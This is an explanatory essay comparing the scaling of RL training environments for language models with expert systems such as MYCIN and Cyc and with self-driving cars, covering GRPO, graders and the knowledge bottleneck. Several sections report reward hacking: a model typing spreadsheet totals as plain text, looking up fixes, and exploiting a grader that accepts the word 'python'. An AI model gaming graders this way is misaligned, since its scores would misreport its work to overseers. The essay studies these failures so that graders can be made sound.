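# Expert systems and self-driving cars as precedents for scaling AI training environments

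## What is environment scaling, and why compare it with expert systems and self-driving cars?

Environment scaling means improving an AI model by giving it more, and more varied, simulated settings to practise in. AI companies use it mainly on large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn first from an enormous amount of text and later by practising in environments such as a copy of a web shop, a repository of program code or an imitation of a spreadsheet application. In a June 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes the companies' bet that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks, across thousands of different environments, will develop problem-solving skills so general that it is in effect AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that could take over nearly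 all knowledge work).

AI developers have tried before to cover enough of the world piece by piece. In the 1980s they wrote specialists' knowledge into expert systems, rule by rule. Later, self-driving companies spent years collecting and simulating rare road situations. Both efforts produced working systems but took much more labour than their early backers expected. Some people in the field see environment scaling as a repeat of these efforts. Others think the comparison fails because today's models learn, and apply some of what they learn to tasks nobody prepared them for.

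### How a model practises

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment startups for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, give the example of an Excel clone. The environment is the simulated spreadsheet application, which consists of the actions the model can take (clicking a cell, typing a formula, opening a menu) and everything that determines what those actions do, such as the files and the current state of the program. A task is one objective within the environment, and it has an instruction and a grader. The instruction might ask for a pivot table, a summary the application computes from a long list of sales, showing the total revenue for each region. The grader, also called a verifier, scores the attempt. For the pivot table, it is a program that compares the finished sheet with a reference solution. For other tasks, it can be a suite of software tests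 or a second language model working from a list of criteria. One spreadsheet clone can support hundreds of tasks, but a coding environment often has just one because setting up a repository takes little work.

Reinforcement learning uses the scores to improve the model's behaviour. The model opens the raw data and chooses an action, the clone responds, and the model chooses again until it stops. Its choices are partly random, so attempts at the same task differ. The training software therefore runs many attempts in parallel, say 64, each in its own copy of the clone. The grader gives a 1 to every attempt that ends with the right table and a 0 to the rest. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actions in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less so.

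The algorithm adjusts the model more strongly when an attempt's score is unusual for its group. GRPO, a common algorithm of this kind, subtracts the group's average score from the attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores spread. Suppose that 2 of the 64 attempts succeed. The average is about 0.03 and the standard deviation about 0.17, so each success gets a value of roughly +5.6 and each failure roughly −0.18. The algorithm therefore strongly reinforces the two successes and weakly penalizes each of the 62 failures. If all 64 attempts fail, or all succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

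This is why buyers care so much about a task's difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. If it never succeeds, the task may also be impossible, unless a person has solved it blind. Once the model succeeds around 70 percent of the time, a lab might drop the task for harder ones.

Nobody tells the model how to make a pivot table in this procedure, but somebody has to define what counts as having made one. That definition can leave room for reward hacking, which means scoring well with the grader without doing what the task was meant to require. If the grader checks only the totals, a model can add up the revenue some other way and type the numbers in as plain text. The sheet earns full marks, but the totals won't update when someone changes the sales data. Barber and Denain report cases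 from coding in which models looked up a solution or found the later version of the repository that already contained the fix. Their interviewees named resistance to reward hacking more consistently than any other mark of quality, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. One founder said that a sound grader takes "many many iterations".

The spreadsheet has to be a clone so that thousands of attempts can run in parallel against a simulator that always resets to the same state. Patel calls this property grindability, and it makes a skill easy to train. Coding has it because every attempt can use an identical copy of the repository. Amazon, however, would detect a thousand automated shoppers at its checkout and block them, so someone must first build an imitation Amazon. Patel thinks the labour of building such copies helps to explain why models had, by mid-2026,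 improved more slowly at operating ordinary software than at coding and mathematics, even though it is just as easy to check whether an order went through.

### Who builds the environments

Reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent example, were first trained on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check. Demand for training environments has since spread to enterprise workflows, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records, and making slides and pivot tables. Barber and Denain found four kinds of environment builder. Specialised startups make almost nothing else. Data firms such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell human-labelled data, now sell environments too, and their main advantage is that they can put many people on a project quickly. AI labs have their own teams, partly to avoid paying a vendor's margin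 and partly to keep their training priorities secret. Software companies also build environments, because they know the obscure details of their own products best. Benchling, which makes software for biologists, has a partnership with Anthropic, though the public details don't show how much environment building it involves.

Anthropic has reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a single year, but such spending remains a small fraction of what labs spend on computing. Good quality is harder to secure than funding. A researcher at one lab complained to Barber and Denain about the large number of useless environments, because so many builders have an AI make a buggy copy of a website and do no further work on it.

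### The two precedents

An expert system is a program that applies if-then rules drawn from human specialists. A developer called a knowledge engineer would ask a physician or a technician how they made decisions, then turn the answers into rules. The program's inference engine chained these rules together to reach a conclusion about a new case. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to work out which components a customer's order needed. An expert system for spreadsheets might have had a rule that if a request asks for an amount by category, the program puts the category in the rows and sums the amount. It would have needed more rules to handle refunds entered as negative sales and a region that two clerks spell differently. When the program failed on a case, it would keep failing on that case until a person added or corrected a rule.

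Self-driving cars added machine learning. Developers gathered recordings from public roads and built simulated traffic, and used both to train and test software that recognises what is around the car and decides what to do. The software could handle ordinary driving fairly soon. The remaining difficulty was the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of what happens, such as a mattress on the motorway or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. A car that drives far enough will certainly meet some of these, even if it never meets a particular one. Spreadsheets have a long tail too, including dates typed as text, two currencies in one column, and subtotals mixed in with the raw data.

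The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use self-driving cars to warn that real-world constraints can slow AI development. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports their case study, in which self-driving followed a similar path of development to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. Self-driving took decades, however, because safety and practical constraints limited how quickly each round of learning could go. A model training in a spreadsheet clone doesn't face those constraints, since it can quickly make thousands of mistakes in an imaginary company's accounts without harming a real one. The driving precedent therefore applies fully only where the clone leaves out something that matters in a real office, because the model then has to learn that part slowly in the office itself.

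A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google, needed for its cars. To sceptics, the gap shows how much data these methods need. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, whom Transformer interviewed, sees human learning as proof that a method needing far less data exists, and expects AI researchers, whether human or AI, to find it quickly.

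### The dispute

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, drew the comparison with expert systems in August 2025, while arguing that data accounts for much of the recent progress that extra computing power can't explain. Forecasters tend to credit that progress to better algorithms. Qwen3, an open model from 2025, performs far better than Llama 2 from 2023, despite having nearly the same architecture and training set-up. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to training data aimed at the skills that companies measure. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes Millidge on the "billions of dollars spent paying PhDs, MDs, and other experts" to write questions and demonstrate their reasoning.

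Millidge sees this as a repeat of the expert-systems era on a larger scale. Companies are again paying specialists to get their knowledge into machines, but the specialists now provide worked examples and practice settings for the model to learn from. This shifts Millidge slightly towards expecting AGI later. If leading models need this much hand-prepared material, Millidge reasons, they still lack the core ability to learn that an AGI must have. Covering every human skill this way would be very slow and expensive, and seems unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence.

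Millidge bases these claims on experience rather than detailed measurements, and proposes a test: train models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on both 2022 and 2025 data, with equal computing power, and see whether the gains come from the recipe or the data. Even if the test showed that they came from the data, as Millidge expects, it would leave open whether each new skill will need as much data as the last. An expert system could not use its first 999 rules to make the thousandth easier to add, but a model that learns might be able to use the skills it already has to learn a new one from less data.

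An online reply to Millidge builds on that possibility. It calls Millidge's view reasonable but sets out an opposite hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, AI companies have assembled a pipeline in which they repeatedly look for economically valuable skills that their models lack, construct environments and data for those skills, and add them to the next big training run. This pipeline could automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if the resulting models still learned far less efficiently than a human brain. That would require money, persistence, and enough skills that repay the cost of training them, but no breakthrough and hardly any generalization.

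The writer also gives reasons why it might go faster. Models already improve somewhat at things they did not train on. Claude, for example, has become better at the video game Pokémon. With enough varied training, each new task might take less preparation than the one before, until a few examples suffice. AI also speeds up the coding that goes into the pipeline, which partly automates building it. One could regard the whole company, with its staff, models and environment factory, as a single learner that picks up skills quickly even though each model inside it learns slowly. If none of this amounts to AGI, faster AI research should still produce whatever new method is missing within years.

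The Pokémon evidence is thin, as the writer partly admits, because the labs say little about what their models train on. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *trust me bro just one more rl scale* in September 2025 that AIs would probably help substantially in making environments but would struggle to make good ones mostly on their own. He was judging the models of the time, and models have become much better at coding since.

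A different objection concerns the pipeline's first step, finding the missing skills. Steve Newman, in *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, observes that some of the most important gaps are in fuzzy, high-level skills that people apply all day without writing them on a to-do list. For example, an analyst who makes a pivot table also notices that the northern region's figures look too good, remembers that the office there changed its accounting in March, and decides whom to ask. A lab can build an environment for each of these skills once someone has identified it, but nobody has a list of them.

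Patel argues from the labs' own behaviour. Either models will soon be able to learn on the job, as people do, and there is no point in teaching them Excel in advance, or they won't, and AGI is not close. People don't rehearse every program they may one day need. At a dinner, a biologist described recent work that included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembled one. An AI researcher there replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model for it. Patel agrees but thinks this misses the point. The slides look the way they do because of how one particular lab prepares them, and next week the biologist will face another small task specific to that lab. Human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each of these tasks.

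Patel considers two replies. The first is that it may be cheaper to teach a skill once, in training, than again for every customer. Patel grants this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but thinks people underrate how much of any job is specific to one company. The second is that the environments may be meant only to produce an automated AI researcher, which will then discover how to make machines learn as people do. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that human researchers have worked on for most of a century, and adds that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make consultants' slides. That last point is weaker than it looks, because a lab that has to earn money while it does research would train models to make slides anyway, whatever it believed about generalization.

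The dilemma also ignores the years before models can learn on the job as well as people do. Patel expects this ability to develop gradually and to take another 5 to 10 years to reach the human level, and until then a model that already knows Excel is worth more than one that doesn't. The 2026 essay allows for this period. In it, training in environments first makes a model competent enough to do real work, and experience on the job then becomes the main source of improvement. Patel also treats it as an open empirical question whether environments alone could be enough, and doubts it mainly for skills like building a business or winning an election, where one attempt takes years and nobody can reset the world and try again.

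### What the answer depends on

Some of the disagreement is about cost. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading AI developers, told Transformer that human expertise is the bottleneck. The company's environments for training models to resist malicious instructions need specialists in attacking AI systems, and the supply of good ones is limited. The pipeline in the reply to Millidge is profitable only while a skill earns more than its environments cost. Environments also need upkeep, because when a software company moves a menu or changes a function, the clone no longer matches the real application. How much this matters depends on whether the model has memorised where the menu was or has learned how to find things in menus.

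Coverage is different from volume. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes more data of a familiar kind, better data for familiar skills, and data for skills missing from the existing stock. A thousand more pivot-table tasks of the usual difficulty add quantity, and harder ones add quality. Only a new kind of task, such as reconciling a bank statement, adds coverage, and the long tail consists of such tasks. How much of the tail a builder has to cover depends on how reliable the system must be. Nobody would ride in a driverless car that handled 99 out of 100 junctions, but an assistant that gets 99 out of 100 pivot tables right may be well worth having if someone catches the error.

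Generalization affects all of these. If practice in one spreadsheet clone also improves a model's work in accounting software it has never seen, each environment teaches more than the tasks it contains, which lowers the total cost of building and maintaining environments. In September 2026, Forethought judged that generalization from reinforcement learning still seemed fairly limited, and that automating AI research might therefore require environments for most parts of the research process. Forethought still expects the data bottleneck to be overcome eventually, because learning algorithms transfer between fields much better than trained models do. For example, the AlphaZero algorithm mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess is no good at Go. If Forethought is right, today's environments matter mostly as a way to make AI good enough at research to find a more efficient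 learning algorithm, which is the step Patel finds so implausible.

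## Why was experts' knowledge so hard to put into programs?

The best-documented expert system is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University began in 1972. It helped physicians identify the bacteria causing a blood infection or, later, meningitis, and choose antibiotics. The team's 1984 book about the project is unusually frank and reprints some of the team's internal arguments. The program's way of reasoning was simple and worked well, but the team admits that it underestimated how hard it would be to put medical knowledge into the program.

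### From interview to rule

Before writing any rules, the knowledge engineer and the specialist had to agree on a vocabulary: which properties of an organism mattered, what to call them and how they were related. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of the book, describes this as the most difficult part. The specialist then told the engineer which rules to add or change, and the engineer made the changes and reran a library of old cases to check for new errors. If there were any, the two discussed the problem and started revising again. Otherwise, the specialist tried new cases until one went wrong, and they went back to revising the rules. They stopped when a substantial number of new cases caused no trouble.

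In an example from 1974, a user adds a rule by typing, in something close to English, that if an organism is a gram-negative rod, is anaerobic, came from the blood and probably entered through the gut, then it is probably a bacteroides. The program prompts the user for a certainty from 1 to 10, and the user types 9. The program then prints the rule in its own vocabulary, with "gram-negative rod" split into a staining result and a shape, and the user approves it. Deciding what the rule should be, and finding out from later cases that it was wrong, took much longer than typing it in.

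### A rule at work

Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* traces this rule: if an organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes E. coli. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which the specialist supplies along with the rule. Certainty factors run from −1, for a hypothesis the evidence rules out, to +1, for one it establishes.

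MYCIN works backwards from its goal. To classify an organism, it collects every rule that draws a conclusion about the organism's class and tests each rule's conditions. If a fact is missing, it looks for other rules that could supply it or prompts the physician. Suppose a rule has three conditions, and MYCIN already has values for all of them: gram-negative at 1.0, rod-shaped at 0.8 and aerobic at 0.6. MYCIN treats a condition as met only if its value is above 0.2. All three are, so the rule fires. The program multiplies the lowest value, 0.6, by the rule's own strength, 0.8, to get 0.48. If a second rule then supports the same conclusion with a strength of 0.4, it removes 0.4 of the remaining doubt, which raises the total to 0.48 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.48), or about 0.69.

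MYCIN had 200 such rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. They were enough for it to give good advice, as specialists from outside Stanford disagreed with its recommendations no more often than with those of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's last chapter, MYCIN and related programs took six doctoral dissertations and at least as much work again by people who weren't studying for a degree.

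### The bottleneck

Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist most closely associated with expert systems, made this difficulty famous. His colleagues had run into it by 1970 in DENDRAL, a program for working out the structure of molecules. Its early versions kept chemical facts inside the program code, so someone had to rewrite a function when a test case included an unfamiliar element or isotope. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, listed acquiring experts' knowledge among the field's important technical problems, and the textbook chapter *Learning Linear Causal Models* cites that paper for the term "knowledge bottleneck". *The Fifth Generation* (1983), which Feigenbaum wrote with Pamela McCorduck, more bluntly calls knowledge acquisition the key bottleneck in artificial intelligence. It compares the work to a cottage industry, in which individual computer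 scientists painstakingly draw out the rules of thumb of individual experts.

Experts' knowledge was hard to put into programs for several reasons. One was that some of it was tacit, meaning that experts could use it but could not fully state it. Xerox had this problem with Pride, an expert system for designing the mechanism that moves paper through a copier. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) report in *Expert Systems* that the knowledge engineers wrote more than 20 dense pages of design knowledge, with over 100 pages of appendices, before anyone wrote code. The engineers then tried to solve new design problems by following the document exactly, which exposed some of what the experts had been doing without mentioning it. A patient colleague who takes instructions literally can therefore draw out part of an expert's tacit knowledge. Bobrow and colleagues recommend watching experts solve problems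 as well as asking them to describe how they do it.

Experts sometimes did not provide the knowledge engineers needed, even when the engineers knew what to ask for. MYCIN's certainty factors combined how likely an organism was with how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated. The rule for burn patients, for example, favoured Pseudomonas over other possible causes because Pseudomonas infections are often fatal and resist most common antibiotics. The team would have liked separate numbers for likelihood and danger, but the specialists were unwilling or unable to be that precise.

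The rules also left out reasons that any physician could have given. One MYCIN rule prohibited giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. A physician knows that the drug stains growing teeth, and might accept stained teeth if nothing else would save the child, but the rule contained only the prohibition. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN as a student, argues in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that stating such background explicitly makes a system easier to understand and modify. The team found that rules good enough to treat patients weren't good enough to teach students, contrary to what it had assumed.

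Experts also disagreed with each other. In February 1976 the team argued by email about certainty factors, in messages that *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints in full. Jan Aikins passed on a warning from a Stanford professor of infectious diseases that even if the specialists at Stanford could agree on the right numbers, those on the East Coast probably wouldn't accept them. Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, replied that if a doctor there disagreed and had data, the team needed to know about it. Both points are reasonable, but neither settles which number to use. The team never found a tool for reaching consensus, and its best solution was to put one person, a "czar", in charge of keeping the rules consistent.

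Relying on a single expert was also risky. The oil-services company Schlumberger built the Dipmeter Advisor to interpret measurements of tilted rock layers in boreholes. Late in the project, the company learned that the expert behind the original rules worked very differently from a number of others in the field.

The rules also interfered with each other, although the team had hoped that a specialist could add one without reading the rest. Clancey showed the problem with three rules about whether to carry an umbrella. Summer counts strongly against rain (−0.9), while heavy clouds and a forecast with a 20 percent chance of rain each count slightly in favour (0.1). For a cloudy summer day with that forecast, the formula MYCIN then used gives −0.71, which is strong evidence against rain. Clancey would have said +0.5, because clouds and a forecast of rain mean much more in a season that usually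 has neither. An extra rule can cover the combination, but three conditions can occur in seven combinations and ten conditions in 1,023. Yu thought that any new blood-infection rule from someone outside the team would probably make the system malfunction.

The exact numbers mattered less than the argument suggested. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding all the certainty factors. Rounding to the nearest 0.2 didn't change the recommended treatment in any of the cases, and allowing only 0, 0.5 and 1 changed it in three. Changing the numbers didn't always change the treatment because one drug often works against many organisms. But the experiment varied only the strength of the rules, so it provides little evidence about conditions that mean something different in combination, as in Clancey's example.

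Many gaps in a program's knowledge showed up only when someone ran it. Bobrow and colleagues warn that at first every case will reveal that something important is missing, and that rules that had seemed simple will turn out to have exceptions. MYCIN's builders kept statistics on how often each rule succeeded and found that some never did, however often the program tried them. Some of these rules contained mistakes. Others covered circumstances so unusual that no test case included them, and the team kept those because much of a specialist's expertise lies in such rules. A program could therefore pass every test even if nobody had checked the rules an unusual patient would need.

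This repair work needed people who understood both the specialists and the software, and there were few of them. Polit recalls in *R1 And Beyond* that several groups at Digital Equipment Corporation competed for the same small supply of AI researchers. The company eventually set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, just to train people to support the systems it already had. According to Bobrow and colleagues, developing XCON from about 700 rules to 3,500 took over 50 person-years. That is at most about one additional rule per person per week, although the same people were also revising old rules and doing other work on the system.

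The Stanford team tried to do without the knowledge engineer by building TEIRESIAS, a program that let a specialist correct the rules directly while looking at a case that had gone wrong. The team considered the experiment a success, but the physicians working on MYCIN never used the whole program routinely. Specialists also had little time, and seemed to have even less in more complex fields.

### Cyc, or writing down common sense

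Most builders of expert systems kept these problems manageable by choosing a narrow task. Bobrow and colleagues told readers to avoid tasks that depended mainly on common sense, which they called a "tar pit". Douglas Lenat had already chosen to work on common sense. In 1984, at a research consortium of American technology companies in Austin, Texas, he started Cyc, a project to write down the everyday knowledge that experts never mention because everyone has it, such as that dead people don't go shopping.

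Lenat expected a shared store of common sense to give specialised programs something to fall back on when a case lay outside their rules. He also expected it to solve the acquisition problem. People learn new things by relating them to what they already know, so a program that starts with almost nothing can learn very little. He reasoned that, with enough hand-written knowledge, Cyc would be able to read ordinary text and ask about whatever it couldn't interpret, and people could stop typing facts in. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected reading to start taking over from hand entry around the mid-1990s.

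Cyc's staff wrote their assertions in a formal language based on logic, but soon found that they couldn't keep them all consistent. For instance, vampires don't exist, but Dracula is a vampire. The staff therefore divided the knowledge into contexts called microtheories, so that assertions had to agree only within a context. They could then keep adding knowledge without resolving every contradiction, but someone now had to decide which contexts each assertion was true in.

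Cyc far outgrew Lenat's estimate. Around 2017 Cycorp, the company Lenat formed to continue the work, counted about 24.5 million assertions and well over 1,000 person-years of labour. Yuxi Liu's critical history of Cyc, published in 2025, gives totals of about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The number of assertions is roughly a hundred times Lenat's forecast, though this is a loose comparison because a single assertion can be a very simple fact. The labour figures are easier to compare, and are three to six times the forecast. Cyc still did not reach the point where it could learn by reading instead of relying on people to write assertions.

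The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos has called Cyc a catastrophic failure because it always needed more knowledge and could not acquire it by itself. Lenat still defended the approach in a 2023 paper with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, arguing that Cyc can show each step of its reasoning from explicit assertions, while language models are often unreliable. Cycorp also found paying customers for its technology. These are real achievements, but Cyc still fell well short of learning on its own.

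Lenat's idea that learning depends on prior knowledge has held up better than the plan for supplying it. Language models also pick up new tasks more easily once they have absorbed a great deal, but they got most of that knowledge from text people had written for other purposes. Cyc is therefore a reason to doubt that the next piece will take almost no work once developers have built enough by hand, but it is a poor argument against learning from data. The optimistic case for environment scaling needs evidence that the work per environment does fall this way, and a large number of finished environments wouldn't be enough to show it.

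### What changes when a system learns

Some of the difficulty came from writing knowledge as rules. Whoever writes a rule has to put a procedure into words, decide how much weight the rule should carry and foresee how it will combine with all the others. Nobody has to do this for a model that learns by practising. If its training includes enough cloudy summer days, it can learn that clouds mean more in summer without a rule for the combination. It may also learn a skill that experts can't explain, provided someone can recognise a good result. An exception doesn't need its own rule, but it may need its own practice case if the model doesn't generalise to it.

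Other problems would affect any method that relies on experts. Physicians who disagree about the right treatment will also disagree about whether a model's answer deserves full marks, and if a company lets one of them decide, that physician fills the same role as an expert system's czar. A set of training tasks could omit an unusual patient nobody thought to include, as could MYCIN's test cases. Good specialists are also still scarce, as Trajectory Labs has found.

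Sometimes there is no expert to ask. Stefik and Conway (1982), in *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge*, pointed out that the usual way of building an expert system assumes that the knowledge already exists and that someone can articulate it. In their own work at Xerox on methods for designing computer chips, neither assumption was always safe. A model that learns by practice can learn a method that nobody has articulated. It can also produce knowledge that nobody had before, but only if the grader can recognise a good answer that no expert has given, as a program that checks mathematical proofs can. Specialists usually still have to set the standard for a treatment plan or a business report.

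## Is a grader easier to write than an expert's rules?

A specialist who sets the standard for a task doesn't have to explain how to meet it, which saves a lot of work for many tasks. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but can be checked almost instantly. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any visitor can quickly tell whether it works.

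People can also make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. Reading a program to see whether it is correct is tedious, but a good set of tests can check any number of programs. This suits environment scaling, because a builder writes the tests once and the model can make thousands of attempts.

Wei derives a "verifier's law" from this, which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. Training works best when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely follows the real quality of the solution, and the checker can rank solutions instead of only accepting or rejecting them. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions. Other tasks meet few of them. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and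 finding out whether a diet of bison and broccoli is good for people would take years. Wei therefore expects AI to be much stronger at tasks that are easy to check.

### What a checker needs to know

XCON configured computer orders, a task that shows which expert knowledge a grader can leave out. In an invented example, a customer orders six circuit boards, which have to go into two cabinets. Each cabinet has three slots and a 25-amp power supply. The boards draw 12, 11, 9, 8, 6 and 4 amps. The 9-amp board controls a disk drive whose cable reaches only the first cabinet.

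A checker has to confirm that every board has a slot, that the boards in each cabinet draw no more than 25 amps in total, and that the disk controller is in the first cabinet. Anyone with the data sheets could write it. Finding a layout takes more thought. The obvious method is to take the boards from largest to smallest and put each in the first cabinet that has enough power left. But the 12-amp and 11-amp boards then leave no room in the first cabinet for the disk controller. An experienced technician would place the disk controller first because it can go in only one cabinet. The obvious method then works for the remaining boards, and puts the 12-amp and 4-amp boards in with the controller.

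A knowledge engineer would have had to learn that trick from the technician and write it as a rule. With a grader, the model can find it by trial and error. Only one of the 64 ways of dividing the boards between the cabinets passes, so a model that guessed would succeed about once in 64 attempts, which is roughly the minimum success rate that labs want. With 20 boards there would be over a million ways to divide them, but the checker would still need only a few sums to check the model's answer.

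The builder still needs the facts about each part and a full list of what makes a layout good. Suppose two of the boards run hot and no technician would put them next to each other, but nobody tells the builder. Rules copied from a technician might keep the boards apart by accident, because they would fill the slots in the technician's usual order. A model that learns from the grader has no such habit to copy, and will put the hot boards together whenever that is convenient. In this respect, a grader needs a more complete account of good work than a set of rules does.

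In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) worry mainly about such unstated requirements. They write for Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments. They call experts' tacit knowledge, skills and experience the bottleneck to further AI progress, much as Feigenbaum did for expert systems. One of their examples is an infrastructure engineer, who has to build systems that keep running when parts fail, resist attacks and cope with growth. Wei's visitor to Instagram would notice none of this until something went wrong. They also argue that a simple scoring script can't measure whether an AI would make an effective lawyer. They propose that specialists work on environments full-time for months, in place of contractors who each write a few tasks.

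Mechanize sells this remedy, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty. Some of the engineer's requirements are also easier to check than the list suggests. For example, an environment can shut down a server and test whether the service stays up. It is much harder to check whether another team can maintain the system in three years, because that depends on judgment and the actual outcome is known too late to train on.

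### What a small error rate does

One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put soundness above everything else, meaning that a high score must show that the model really did the task. To see why, suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at hard tasks and succeeds in 2 percent of them. If the grader passes all 200 successes but also wrongly passes 1 percent of the 9,800 failures, or 98 attempts, then only 67 percent of the 298 attempts it rewards are real successes.

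In general, if *p* is the share of attempts that truly succeed, *t* the share of successes that the grader passes and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly passes, the share of rewarded attempts that are real is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With a grader that passes every real success (*t* = 1), this gives:

| True success rate | 0.1% of failures pass | 1% of failures pass | 5% of failures pass |
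|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 67% | 29% |
| 10% | 99% | 92% | 69% |
| 30% | over 99% | 98% | 90% |

The same grader is thus much less trustworthy on hard tasks, because there are many more failures for it to misjudge. Labs still want tasks this hard. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0, 5 and 30 percent, since some of the tasks the model always fails at first become learnable as it improves. Graders can also be too strict. If the grader in the example rejected half of the real successes, only 100 of the 198 attempts it rewarded would be correct.

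These figures make random errors look worse than they are. If the 98 wrongly passed attempts have nothing in common, each kind of failure earns a reward only about once in a hundred tries, while a real success earns one every time. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) analysed a simplified mathematical model of GRPO and found that the direction of learning depends on *t* − *f*. When it is positive, failures gradually die out, and grading errors mainly slow learning. At zero the AI learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. In the example the value is 0.99, so the AI should still learn the task.

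In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested the effect of random grading errors when training models on short Python problems. When they swapped every pass and fail in as many as 20 percent of the groups of attempts, an 8-billion-parameter model still ended within about one percentage point of one trained without errors, although the uncertainty ranges allowed for larger losses. But they drew new random errors each time, so the model had no consistent grading error to exploit.

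Real graders do have fixed blind spots. Suppose that all 98 wrongly passed attempts used the same trick, such as typing totals into the spreadsheet as plain text. The trick earns a full reward every time, as real work does, so the algorithm makes both more common. If they grow in proportion until 90 percent of attempts pass, about 60 percent of attempts will be real successes, 30 percent will use the trick and 10 percent will be failures that the grader catches. The same grader, unchanged, now passes three-quarters of all failures. The scores alone would not reveal the problem, because they have risen throughout. The trick can also spread faster than real skill, because it may work on hundreds of tasks that each need a different solution.

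*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found this pattern in many of them. The most important factor was whether the model could find an error in the grader and exploit it repeatedly. In one experiment, the grader wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model trained with it got 0.6 percent of its arithmetic problems right, compared with 85.6 percent for one trained with a sound grader. When a different trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. Most of the studies used small models and mathematical problems, and none had trained models with faulty graders on long tasks that involve using software.

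This explains the repeated revision that Barber and Denain's interviewees described. A bad grader wastes both the money spent on writing it and the computing used for training, which Mechanize estimates at about $2,400 per task.

### How often coding graders are wrong

Software tests should be among the best graders, since they run quickly and give a definite answer. The best evidence about their faults comes from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for measuring models. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real problem reports in open-source Python projects. A model proposes a code change, called a patch, which is graded by running the tests that came with the project's own fix. Three software engineers reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

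OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 tasks that the o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in the tests or instructions of 59.4 percent of them. One task's tests required a function called get_annotation, which the instructions never mentioned, so a correct patch that used any other name failed. Another task described one bug, but its tests covered three. Tasks that a model often fails are more likely to be faulty, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 tasks were perfect, about 16 percent of all 500 tasks would still be faulty.

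Tests can also be too lenient. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for the same benchmark and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected almost 20 percent of the patches, and the leading system's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. In one task, 25 patches worked only if the user's password was text, the only kind of input the original tests had tried. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an automated auditor searched for inputs on which passing patches behaved differently from the project's own fix, and rejected 26.8 percent of the patches.

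Both results depend on treating the project's own fix as the standard, and stronger tests can reject a good alternative. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues found new tests that did this in 53 of the 500 tasks and had to revise or remove them before the main evaluation. Gupta and Joshi describe a worse case, in which 61.9 percent of the repair tests written by a language model were defective and rejected even the reference patch.

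OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all the tasks and repaired or removed 480. Fewer than 480 were badly wrong, because 223 of the repairs changed only grading files, often to stop a script from running irrelevant tests. But 141 tasks had tests that required something the instructions never mentioned.

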